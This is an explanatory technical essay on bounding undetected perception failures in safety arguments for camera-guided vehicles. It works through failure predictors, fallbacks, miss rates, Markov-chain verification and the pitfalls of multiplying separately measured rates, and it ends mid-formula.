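# Bounding undetected perception failures in a closed-loop safety argument

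## What an undetected perception failure is and how it is counted

Many robots, cars and aircraft steer using learned perception. A neural network trained on example images estimates the vehicle's position from camera images, and a controller steers by that estimate. Such networks are usually accurate but occasionally badly wrong, often with no outward sign. Engineers therefore add a failure predictor, a second component that monitors perception during operation and raises an alarm if it appears to be failing. The alarm triggers a fallback, which is an action or a simpler controller that does not rely on the suspect estimate.

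One hazard that remains under this arrangement is that perception fails and the predictor raises no alarm. A safety argument, which is a developer's documented justification for putting a system into use, must quantify this event. This requires a definition precise enough that two people counting such events in the same test data would get the same total.

### The loop

The running example is an aircraft that taxis by camera. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system of this kind, built around a network called TaxiNet. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and the network uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error (the distance in meters from the center line) and the heading error (the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and that line). The controller converts the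 two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. The loop is closed because a wrong estimate changes where the aircraft goes, and so changes every picture that follows. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the center line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also gave the loop a failure predictor and a fallback. The predictor checks each image against rules extracted from the network. If an image fails the check, the system reads the camera again, and after a set number of failed checks in a row it aborts or enters a fail-safe state. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The pass rate does not measure how many of the passing images the network had misread, which is what matters for safety.

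A fallback needs its own safety case. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone whose fallback is to land immediately, which is dangerous if the drone is above trees or a road. Their controller therefore steers so that the vehicle can always reach a safe place using only measurements that do not depend on the network.

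### The perception contract and the perception fault

Control engineers can often prove that a loop stays safe, provided the position estimate is never off by more than some stated amount. That stated error bound is the perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out the structure. If x is the true state of the vehicle at one time step and e stands for the environment (light, rain, fog), then the next state is

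x′ = f(x, g(h(x, e))),

where h is perception, g the controller and f the physics of the vehicle. The contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable perception outputs, and it must meet two conditions relative to a set R of safe states. The first is conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment the contract covers, the real perception output falls inside M(x). The second is correctness: from any state in R, every output in M(x) leads the controller to a next state that is again in R.

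The proof then proceeds by induction. The vehicle starts in R. Conformance ensures that the output is inside M(x), and correctness ensures that the next state is in R, where the same two steps apply again. Engineers can check correctness mathematically because it depends only on the controller and the physics. Conformance is harder to check because it depends on how a neural network behaves in different weather. Miao and colleagues note that earlier work validated it empirically, on recorded inputs and outputs.

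A perception fault is an output that breaks the contract. In the notation of Sinha and colleagues, the error is the true state minus the estimated state, and a fault occurs whenever that error lies outside the set the controller can tolerate. Suppose the taxiing proof tolerates cross-track estimates that are off by up to 2 meters. If the aircraft is 3 meters left of the line and the network estimates 0.5 meters left, the 2.5-meter error is a fault, although the aircraft is still well inside its 8-meter limit. An error of 1.9 meters is not a fault, even if it causes poor steering. A fault can also occur without a bug. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) point out in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that a network can execute exactly as programmed and still give a wrong answer on an image unlike its training data.

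After a single fault, the proof no longer implies anything about the next state, though the aircraft may still stay on the taxiway. A good next estimate does not restore the guarantee, because correctness applies only from states in R and the vehicle may have left R in the meantime. Sinha and colleagues simulated 20 taxi runs using a network trained only on images from clear mornings. Rain began 20 seconds into each run, the estimates degraded at once, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. Miao and colleagues applied a correction, built on a contract learned from data, to 45 simulated driving scenarios in which faulty perception had led to safety violations. The correction kept 33 of them safe. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the real perception output did not conform to the learned contract.

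The number of faults in a test depends on where the designer sets the bound. Sinha and colleagues treat this choice as a tradeoff between a wide bound, which forces the controller to drive cautiously all the time, and a narrow one, which classifies more estimates as faults and triggers the fallback more often. A fault count is therefore hard to interpret without the contract that specifies the bound.

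### When a failure counts as undetected

Satellite navigation engineers have dealt with the same hazard for decades, under the name "hazardous misleading information". Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, define the event for a whole operation, such as one landing approach. It occurs when the system declares its position usable, the true error exceeds a fixed limit, and no effective warning reaches the user within a fixed time. The time limit matters because an alarm that sounds after the aircraft has left the taxiway is too late to help. A predictor therefore counts as silent unless its alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work. An undetected failure is a perception fault during which the predictor is silent in this sense.

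For camera-guided landing, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write the risk as a single probability with "and" in the middle:

P( |estimate − truth| > limit **and** test statistic < alarm threshold ).

In their system, a network marks points such as the runway's corners in the image, and a solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The test statistic measures how far the marked points are from where they would be if the solver's answer were right. Their analysis shows why the two halves of the event must be considered together. If the network misplaces points in a pattern that perfectly fits another aircraft position, the solver moves to that wrong position and the test statistic stays near zero. The faults that shift the estimate most can therefore be the ones the test is least able to detect.

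Nobody can tell during normal operation whether a fault occurred, because, as Yan and colleagues stress, the true position is usually unavailable then. Filling in the counts below requires a simulator or an independent reference measurement.

### Four outcomes and three numbers

This example uses 10,000 test runs, each a complete taxi to the runway. A run goes in the "fault" row if at least one perception fault occurs. It counts as missed if any fault passes without an alarm in time, even if the predictor raises an alarm later. The figures are invented, and later sections reuse them.

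| | Alarm in time | Predictor silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perception fault | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| No fault | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The 10 missed runs are the undetected failures. People report them as a share of three different totals, and the resulting rates are easy to mix up.

- **Miss rate:** 10 of the 100 runs with a fault, or 10%. This is the probability of silence given a fault, and its complement, 90%, is the coverage. An engineer comparing two predictors on the same perception system wants this number.
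- **Joint probability:** 10 of all 10,000 runs, or 0.1%. This is the probability that a run contains a fault and the predictor is silent. An operator planning a million runs a year would expect about 1,000 undetected failures.
- **Probability of a fault given silence:** 10 of the 9,415 silent runs, or about 0.11%. It concerns someone who knows that no alarm sounded and wonders whether to trust that particular run.

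The joint probability and the probability of a fault given no alarm are nearly equal here only because the predictor raises no alarm on most runs. If the designer changes it to raise an alarm on half of the good runs, and it still misses the same 10 faults, the joint probability stays at 0.1%. The probability of a fault given no alarm rises to 10 in 4,960, about 0.2%, although no more aircraft are in danger. If instead rain makes faults ten times as common, 1,000 in 10,000 runs, while the miss rate stays at 10% and the false-alarm rate is unchanged, the predictor misses 100 faults and the joint probability rises from 0.1% to 1%.

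Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* for classifiers that may decline to answer, for instance in medical diagnosis. They argue that the right figure to give a patient who has received a result is the probability of an error given that the system accepted its own answer. To judge the system as a whole, they use the joint probability of error and acceptance, since it covers every case that enters, including those the system later rejects.

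On the 9,900 runs without a fault, the contract holds and the closed-loop proof applies. On the 90 runs with a timely alarm, the fallback takes over, and safety rests on the case made for the fallback. The remaining 10 runs have a fault and no timely alarm, so neither protection applies. Their share of all runs is the joint probability that the safety argument must bound. It is an upper limit on how often undetected faults cause harm, since some of the 10 runs will end safely by luck. It equals the fault rate times the miss rate (1% × 10%) only when both rates describe the same runs. Multiplying rates from separate tests can give a badly wrong result.

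The unit of counting needs equal care, because perception test results usually come per image and a run contains many images. If each of 1,000 images in a run has a 0.1% chance of an undetected fault, the chance of at least one in the run could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the faults all fall in the same 0.1% of runs, to 100%, if every run contains exactly one. Independent faults would give 63%, but successive images of the same wet taxiway are hardly independent. In navigation, Yan and colleagues similarly require anyone converting the risk at one instant into the risk of an operation to align the definitions of the event and account for dependence over time.

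### What predictors use, and why a ranking score is not enough

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) sorts external predictors, those separate from the perception network, by their input. Some examine the input image, for example for unusual brightness or noise. Because they use no information about the network, they have trouble predicting which images it will get wrong. A second group compares the network's internal activations with patterns recorded in training. A third tests the network's outputs, for example for an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames. A fourth checks the result against another sensor, such as a laser scanner. Most of these methods carry no guarantee about their miss rate, but a later section covers a way to obtain one.

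Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three predictors to detect errors in a network that locates the runway in landing images. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, one tested simple image properties such as brightness, and one examined the network's internal features. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. Together, the predictors caught errors on 9.7% of all images, missed them on 10.5%, and raised false alarms on another 31.1%. These shares give a joint probability of 10.5%, a miss rate of 52% (10.5 out of 20.2), and an 18% probability of error given silence (10.5 out of the 59.2% of images that raised no alarm). With errors and alarms this frequent, the three numbers are far apart. None of them could be used directly in a proof about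 whole landings, because they are per image and count a poorly placed or missing box around the runway as an error.

Research papers often report none of the three and instead give an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A predictor typically produces a score, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen good case, so guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. It summarizes all possible thresholds, but a deployed predictor uses only one, and the share of failures it misses can depend heavily on which. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a detector meant to flag images of a kind absent from the training data. On one set of such images, it had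 an AUROC of 89.9%. It missed 50.9% of them when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms, and 17.0% when the threshold gave 19.6% false alarms.

The AUROC also doesn't measure how often perception fails, which Traub and colleagues consider a flaw. In the rain example above, faults became ten times as common, but the predictor ranked good and bad runs as well as before. Its AUROC would have stayed the same, while the aircraft would have had ten times as many undetected failures.

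## Putting the undetected-failure term into the closed-loop proof

To bound the risk of a whole run, an engineer can sort all possible runs into groups, bound the probability of harm in each group with the evidence that suits it, and add up the bounds.

### Deriving the inequality

Call a taxi run unsafe if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees away from the center line. Let M stand for a missed fault: the run contains a perception fault, and no alarm comes in time for the fallback to work. Let H stand for a handover: the fallback takes control at some point, whether the alarm was right or wrong. In every run, either M happens, or H happens without M, or neither happens. So

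P(unsafe) = P(unsafe, M) + P(unsafe, H, no M) + P(unsafe, no H, no M).

Since the contract proof no longer applies after a fault, the argument assumes the worst and replaces P(unsafe, M) with the larger P(M). In a run with a handover and no missed fault, the aircraft was still recoverable when the fallback took control, so the run can end badly only if the fallback fails. A run with neither M nor H contains no fault at all, since a fault would have led either to a timely alarm and a handover or to a miss. The contract held from start to finish. Substituting gives

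P(unsafe run) ≤ P(fault and no timely alarm) + P(fallback entered and fails) + P(unsafe although the contract held and no fallback was entered).

These are the miss term, the fallback term and the residual term. The miss term is the joint probability, which is 10 in 10,000 in the invented taxi test. The derivation does not require perception and the predictor to fail independently.

### Which evidence each term needs

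The control proof reduces the residual term to zero as long as all its assumptions hold, and the contract is only one of them. On an icy taxiway, the aircraft might slide off despite perfect position estimates because the physics model no longer holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring each assumption behind a design-time proof separately at run time, then combining the monitors' outputs into a single measure of confidence that the guarantee still applies.

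The miss term needs statistical evidence from runs in which engineers know the ground truth, because no theorem about the controller limits how often a neural network errs without its predictor flagging the error.

The fallback term needs both a design-time proof that the fallback works from every state in which it may receive control, and tests that measure how often it is called on. The proof has to cover more states than the contract proof does, because a timely alarm may still come after a bad estimate has pushed the aircraft somewhere the normal controller would never have taken it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) divides the work similarly for a system in which a learned component proposes actions and a checker accepts or rejects them. Its theorem bounds the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal, for any learned component, and accounts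 for the safety of the fallback once, at design time.

False alarms count in the fallback term because a fallback can fail even when perception was fine. In the taxi test, the predictor raised a timely alarm on 585 of 10,000 runs, and 495 of those alarms were false. Suppose the fallback, braking to a stop, fails once in 100 uses. The fallback term is then 5.85 runs in 10,000, of which 4.95 follow false alarms, and the whole bound is 15.85 in 10,000.

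Now suppose the designer makes the predictor more sensitive, so that misses fall from 10 to 5 while false alarms triple to 1,485. The fallback takes over in 1,580 runs and fails in 15.8 of them, and the bound rises to 20.8. With a fallback that fails only once in 1,000 uses, the same change would lower the bound from about 10.6 to 6.6. The change removes 5 misses but adds 995 handovers, so it lowers the bound only if the fallback fails in fewer than about 0.5% of uses.

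Using one failure rate for all handovers is a simplification. Heavy rain can both blind the camera and lengthen the braking distance, so the fallback may fail more often after real faults than after false alarms. Engineers who test the fallback only in dry weather will underestimate its failure rate.

A model of highway driving illustrates how large the fallback term can become. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) simulated a car whose perception could recognize a hazard, recognize it late, miss it or detect one that wasn't there. They used recordings of German highway traffic to estimate an average of one hazard every 18 seconds. If the car missed one hazard in 10,000 and always responded safely to those it recognized immediately, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving was almost 2%. If that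 response failed once in a million times, the probability rose above 80%, because the car meets well over a million hazards in that time and nearly all of them require the response.

False alarms barely changed the result in the same model, but Popov and colleagues had assumed that false alarms were infrequent and very unlikely to end in an accident. The finding does not carry over to a drone whose fallback is to land wherever it is.

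### Choices that change the number

Two teams can apply the inequality to the same vehicle and get different totals, because the miss term depends on what counts as a fault, how early an alarm must come, and the unit of counting.

The contract defines what counts as a fault, and its bound should reflect what the vehicle can tolerate. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) uses a position error of about 1 meter, half the width of a lane, as a benchmark for a dangerous fault because an error of that size can place another car in the wrong lane. The direction of an error also matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups distance and speed errors that make a dangerous situation look safe with outright failures to detect an object, because in both cases the car may not brake when it should. Errors in the other direction cause needless braking.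 A contract can therefore allow a larger error in one direction than in the other, provided the control proof does the same.

The predictor's miss rate has to be measured using the contract's definition of a fault. Suppose the contract tolerates errors up to 2 meters, but the tests score the predictor on errors above 1 meter. Most of the test errors may lie between 1 and 2 meters, which the contract tolerates, so the measured miss rate may be higher or lower than the miss rate for errors above 2 meters.

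The deadline for an alarm depends on how far the vehicle can travel before the fallback takes effect. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the center line. If it taxis at 5 meters per second, pointed 10 degrees away from the line, it drifts sideways at about 0.9 meters per second. If it starts 3 meters from the line and needs 2 meters of sideways room to brake, it can drift 3 meters further before it must start braking. The alarm and the handover together must therefore take less than about 3.5 seconds.

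Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, states the general condition for mobile networks under learned control: the largest possible excursion during the total delay must stay inside the set of states from which the fallback can recover. The delay includes the predictor's own lag, so a predictor that averages ten images gives steadier output but responds later. Suppose that for 5 of the 90 faults caught in the taxi test, the alarm came in the last second before the deadline. With the same network and predictor, a heavier aircraft that needed the alarm a second sooner would have 15 missed runs instead of 10.

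The unit of counting affects the number most, because engineers must convert results per image into a limit per run. The probability that a run contains at least one missed fault is at most the number of images times the probability per image, even if the images are dependent. For a run of 1,000 images and a limit of 1 in 10,000 runs, this conservative bound requires a joint probability of at most 1 in 10 million per image. Few test sets could support that figure, so engineers have a strong incentive to argue that one bad image is harmless and that only several in a row matter. That argument can be sound, but the calculation then depends on how long misses last.

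### Working the budget backwards

A designer often starts from the acceptable risk and asks how good the predictor must be. Suppose at most 1 run in 10,000 may be unsafe, faults occur in 1% of runs, and the residual term is zero. With a perfect fallback, the whole budget goes to the miss term:

0.01 × miss rate ≤ 0.0001, so the miss rate may be at most 1%.

If the designer reserves half the budget for the fallback, the limit on the miss rate falls to 0.5% of faults. The predictor in the taxi test misses 10%, twenty times that limit.

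The other half of the budget allows 0.5 fallback failures in 10,000 runs. If the fallback takes over in about 6% of runs, as in the taxi test, it may fail at most once in 1,200 uses. If reducing false alarms cut handovers to 2% of runs, the limit would relax to once in 400 uses.

These limits hold only for the assumed fault rate. If faults occur in 10% of runs during a rainy season, the allowed miss rate drops to 0.1%, or 0.05% with half the budget reserved. The designer can use the budget to see which improvement would help most. Halving the fault rate doubles the allowed miss rate, as does doubling the miss term's share of the budget, and improving perception may be easier than building a predictor that misses only one fault in 200.

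Sinha and colleagues prove a complete guarantee of this kind for one controller and fallback, which a later section works through.

### Following errors around the loop

The inequality counts every missed fault as an unsafe run. This gives a useful bound when faults are rare, but some perception systems err often and still steer acceptably. When Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's position estimates into five classes, from far left to far right, 37.6% of the test images were in the wrong class. If each of those counted as a fault, almost every run would contain one, and the bound would be useless.

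They instead followed the errors around the loop using a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Their model replaces the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities for each true state.

The table comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network outputs each class for each true class. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of the 11,108 test images. The network classified 4,748 of these as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right", so the model uses probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%. At each step, the model draws a position estimate and a heading estimate from the table rows for the true state. The controller's rules convert the pair into a command to go straight, turn left or turn right, and a fixed rule moves the aircraft to its next position and heading. The model has end states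 for leaving the taxiway and for turning too far. The program PRISM then computes the probability of reaching an end state within a chosen number of steps.

Part of the calculation can be done by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the center line, pointing straight. The network correctly outputs "center" with probability 84.2% and wrongly outputs "pointing left" with probability 30.4%. The controller responds to that pair by turning right, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 25.6%. The aircraft is now right of center and pointing right. If the network next outputs "center" (33.9%) and "pointing left" (10.7%), the controller turns right again and the aircraft passes the 35-degree limit. This sequence has probability 0.256 × 0.339 × 0.107, or 0.93%. Other combinations of errors bring the total chance of passing the limit within two steps to 0.98%.

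### Adding the guard to the model

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added their failure predictor, which they call a run-time guard, to the model. They had derived its rules from the network's internal activity on a separate set of 5,554 images. Each rule describes a pattern of neuron values that appeared on those images only when the error exceeded 1 meter or 5 degrees. In the model, each reading passes the guard with probability 82.1%, the pass rate on the main test set, and the system aborts after ten failed readings in a row.

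The controller now acts only on images that pass the guard, so the old confusion matrix no longer describes the estimates it receives. The matrix should instead give the probability of each estimate conditional on both the true state and the image passing the guard. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore rebuilt it using only the images that passed.

| True state | Correct, all images | Correct, passing images |
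|---|---:|---:|
| Far left | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Left | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| Center | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Right | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| Far right | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| Pointing left | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Pointing straight | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Pointing right | 51.6% | 63.2% |

Most rows improve, but the row for an aircraft to the right of the center line gets worse because the network had correctly classified 353 of the 407 images the guard rejected from that position. On the left, the network had misclassified 484 of the 525 rejected images. An engineer who kept the old matrix, or scaled every error down by one average coverage figure, would have underestimated the errors on the right.

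The guard misses most position-class errors. The network misclassified 4,178 positions, and roughly 3,100 of those images passed the guard, a miss rate of about 75%. This may be partly because the rules target errors above a fixed size, not wrong classes. Yet in the hand calculation, the guard reduces the chance of turning too far within two steps from 0.98% to 0.43%, mainly because it is better at catching one dangerous confusion. The network classified the aircraft as "pointing left" in 211 of the 1,972 images where it pointed right, and only 76 of those errors passed the guard. A single average miss rate would have hidden this benefit because it weights every error equally, including those the controller easily corrects.

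The full PRISM analysis, over up to 30 steps, also gave lower probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far when the guard was on. The probability of aborting was around one in a million. The model stops at the abort, so it measures how often the fallback takes over but not whether the fallback works. Re-reading the camera also takes no time in the model, since the aircraft does not move until an image passes or the system aborts. On a real taxiway, ten failed readings would use up part of the time available for a safe handover.

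The error probabilities are estimated from a finite set of images, so both they and the final answer are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program, FACT, to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the probability of an unsafe outcome. The intervals were narrower with the guard, but the method could not handle more than four steps within two hours. The researchers also left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking far left for far right. In the one case where they could compute the interval both ways, including those transitions made very little difference. Leaving them out could matter more over a longer run, since an error absent from a few hundred images may still occur.

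### Intervals instead of single estimates

Later work builds the uncertainty into the model. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the checking program searches those ranges for the worst case. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied this to a car that must detect an obstacle and brake. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin (a later section describes the method). They then widen every interval, because the detection probability also varies within a bin.

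The whole model is trustworthy only if every interval contains its true value. If there are 20 bins and the designer wants 95% confidence overall, each interval can have at most a 5% / 20 = 0.25% chance of being wrong, so each needs 99.75% confidence. This works even if the errors in different bins are related.

In a simulation with a known detection probability, a car approached from 50 meters away at 20 meters per second. The widened intervals gave a range that contained the true probability of avoiding a collision at every bin width tested. Results from models that used the raw frequencies, or confidence intervals without the extra widening, generally did not include the true probability unless the bins were very narrow. A model built from single estimates, like the one in the main taxiing analysis, can therefore overstate safety even when the calculation is exact.

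Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check on whether the model still fits when the vehicle moves to a new environment. Their guarantee for the original environment has two layers:

P over datasets [ P over runs (safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is the share of runs that will be safe, which is at least 1 − β. The outer probability, at least 1 − α, is the chance that the engineers have drawn a dataset whose intervals contain the true values. Lowering α widens the intervals, which lets the checker consider worse cases and so raises β. With α = 5%, one dataset in 20 could produce a false claim about β.

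They collect runs in the new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error frequencies lie inside the old intervals. They take the median of these probabilities over all states as the confidence that the model still applies.

They first tested a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and took 200 estimates in each. From the farthest starting corner, the model guaranteed success in at least 69.1% of runs at α = 5%. In simulation, under conditions like those of the training data, the agent succeeded every time. The guarantee held but was loose, because each tile groups many positions together and the checker uses the worst case among them. In a separate comparison, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from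 3.6% to 99.98%.

The environment check clearly separated the extreme cases. The median confidence was between 65% and 78% in four datasets from unchanged conditions, and zero in ten datasets with a large bias in the target estimates, where the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model. They used the median over all states because the minimum reacts too strongly to states with few data. But new conditions could break the model in almost half of all states, including every state near the barrier, without lowering the median much.

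A second test used a network that located a toy car on a hill from noisy images. From two starting states already well on the way to the top, the model gave a lower bound of 99.91% on the chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps. The method produced about 23,000 transitions for this two-variable problem, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as its main limitation.

### Loops with an imperfect monitor

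Neither of these interval models includes a failure predictor. To add one, an engineer would have to re-estimate every interval on the inputs the predictor lets through, as in the taxiing study, and add the handovers as transitions. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer images for each interval, which widens the intervals.

A more direct approach is to model the monitor itself as an unreliable sensor. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek did this in a 2026 paper, using a measured miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of detection delays to bound the risk of failure over a fixed period. The miss and fallback terms require these quantities. Al-Eryani adds that such a bound covers only random errors. There is no error rate to estimate for an attacker who can make a safe and an unsafe trajectory produce identical measurements.

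Much of the other recent work proves guarantees about false alarms but studies misses experimentally. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) monitors a mathematical certificate whose expected decrease over time establishes a safety property. It guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level over all sampling times, but evaluates the monitor's accuracy empirically. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) similarly bounds the probability of a false alarm within an episode, for learned functions meant to show that a system stays in a safe region. These guarantees limit unnecessary handovers but do not bound the miss term, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy both.

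van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, go further and construct monitors that make no classification errors at all, provided that a known probabilistic model describes the system. Their definition of an error is a special one, however. A correct monitor raises an alarm when the observations make an unsafe state more probable than a set threshold. If the system is in an unsafe state that the observations make look unlikely, the correct monitor stays silent. For a safety argument about perception, that run would still be an undetected failure.

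### When misses persist

The models of Păsăreanu, Cleaveland and Peper all assume that, given the vehicle's true state, each new estimate is independent of the earlier ones. In these models, a network that has just misread the taxiway in low sun is no more likely to misread it a fraction of a second later than on any other day. This assumption can make the computed probability of failure far too low.

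Suppose harm requires three undetected bad images in a row, and each image has a 1% chance of being one. If the images are independent, the chance that any given three are all bad is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million.

Now suppose that after one miss the next image is also a miss with probability 0.9, while the overall share of misses stays at 1%. The chance becomes

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81%,

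which is 8,100 times higher. Over a run of 1,000 images, independence predicts at least one harmful sequence in about 1 run in 1,000. With persistence, such a sequence occurs in about 56% of runs. A test that reports only the 1% miss share per image cannot distinguish the two cases.

A persistence of 0.9 means that the average miss lasts ten frames. This is realistic for at least one detector, a network that Popov and colleagues trained to find objects in laser-scanner data. They estimated that its misses lasted, on average, between a handful of frames and about 50. If misses were independent and occurred at a 1% rate, nearly all would end after one frame.

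Persistence lowers the risk if a single missed fault is enough to cause harm, because the same number of bad images falls into fewer runs. In the example above, a run of 1,000 images contains about 10 bad ones on average either way. With independent misses, practically every run would contain at least one, whereas with persistence more than a third of runs would have none. Whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk therefore depends on the definition of harm in the safety argument. The assumption is dangerous precisely when the argument relies on harm needing several misses in a row.

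Driving simulations support the claim that duration matters. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced a car's perception with a model that switches between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead. They separately varied the share of time the vehicle went undetected and the average length of each gap in detection, up to 10 seconds, and ran each setting at least 30 times. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more than how often the car detected the vehicle.

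In the highway model, making overlooked hazards last longer had no visible effect because Popov and colleagues gave each one a fixed probability of ending in an accident, whatever its duration. The result is therefore not evidence that long misses are harmless.

The same problem affects the guard's re-readings in the taxiing model. If the images were independent, ten checks in a row would fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million per step. But a second photograph from the same spot in the same light will probably fail for the same reason as the first. If each failed check had a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7% per step. The aircraft would then abort often, and the fallback term, which is negligible under independence, could exceed the entire budget.

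The remedy is to add memory to the model. Its state can record whether the last image was a miss, as in Piazzoni and colleagues' two-state model, or it can record a lasting condition, such as rain or low sun, that changes the error probabilities. *The missing link* (2021) argues that the formula connecting single-frame errors to harmful sequences should itself vary with the conditions. In its example, a car is turning left across traffic. Several position errors in a row can produce a wrong speed estimate for an oncoming vehicle, and the probability of such a sequence may differ between rain and dry weather.

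In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues extended the highway model in this direction. They split driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going fast, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They estimated the rates of moving between these states from recordings of human drivers. Each braking state has its own rate at which an overlooked hazard develops into an accident or a late detection.

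To estimate persistence, engineers need uninterrupted recordings in which they know the true state at every frame and log the predictor's alarms alongside the perception errors. A shuffled set of labeled images is enough for a confusion matrix, but it contains no information about how long a miss lasts.

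## Why separately measured rates cannot simply be multiplied

Undetected failures are rare, so measuring their probability directly takes a huge amount of testing. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated that, in their best case, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labeled camera frames. The labeling alone would cost over a trillion euros.

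Measuring two larger probabilities and multiplying them takes far less data than measuring one very small probability directly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Checking that directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If two sensing systems fail approximately independently, the paper argues, about 100,000 examples are enough to test each one separately, since two rates of roughly 1 in 30,000 multiply to about 1 in a billion.

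For a perception system and its failure predictor, the multiplication is exact under one condition. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(fault and silent) = P(fault) × P(silent given fault).

This formula requires the miss rate, its last factor, to describe the same faults, in the same proportions, as occur in operation. It does not assume independence. In the invented taxi test, both rates came from the same 10,000 runs, so 1% × 10% gave the correct 0.1%.

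A predictor's miss rate is an average over many kinds of fault, and it changes when the mix of faults changes. A team that takes the rate from somewhere else, such as a supplier's data sheet or a test of last year's network, is wrongly treating it as a fixed property of the predictor.

### An example with rain

Suppose 90% of taxi runs take place in clear weather, where 0.1% of runs have a fault and the predictor misses 5% of those faults. The other 10% take place in rain, where 9.1% of runs have a fault and the predictor misses half. In 10,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

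| Weather | Runs | Runs with a fault | Miss rate | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 9,000 | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Rain | 1,000 | 91 | 50% | 45.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 46% | 45.95 |

The true joint probability is 0.46%, almost five times the result of multiplying the average miss rate by the overall fault rate. Weighting the two miss rates by how often each kind of weather occurs gives an average of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and multiplying that by the 1% fault rate gives 0.095%.

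The team weighted by runs, but the miss rate is an average over faults. Rain makes up 10% of the runs but 91% of the faults, so the overall miss rate is close to the rainy one. Testers can make the same mistake without calculating an average. If they insert artificial perception errors at random points in ordinary recordings, nine out of ten will land in clear weather, and the test will give a miss rate near 9.5% even if the predictor catches artificial errors exactly as often as real ones.

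Popov and Strigini (2010) warn against this procedure in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. They study systems in which a checker looks for errors in a main program's output, as the predictor does for perception. Testers commonly divide the possible inputs into classes, estimate the checker's coverage in each class, and weight the estimates by how often each class occurs. This weighted average is generally not the coverage needed for the multiplication.

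### The covariance term

The size of the error has an exact formula. Let x be a condition, such as a particular combination of weather and light, and let X be a condition drawn at random from the operational distribution. Write θ(x) for the probability of a perception fault in condition x, and m(x) for the probability that the predictor misses a fault that occurs there. The joint probability in condition x is θ(x) × m(x). Averaging over all conditions gives

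P(fault and silent) = E[θ(X) × m(X)] = E[θ(X)] × E[m(X)] + Cov(θ(X), m(X)),

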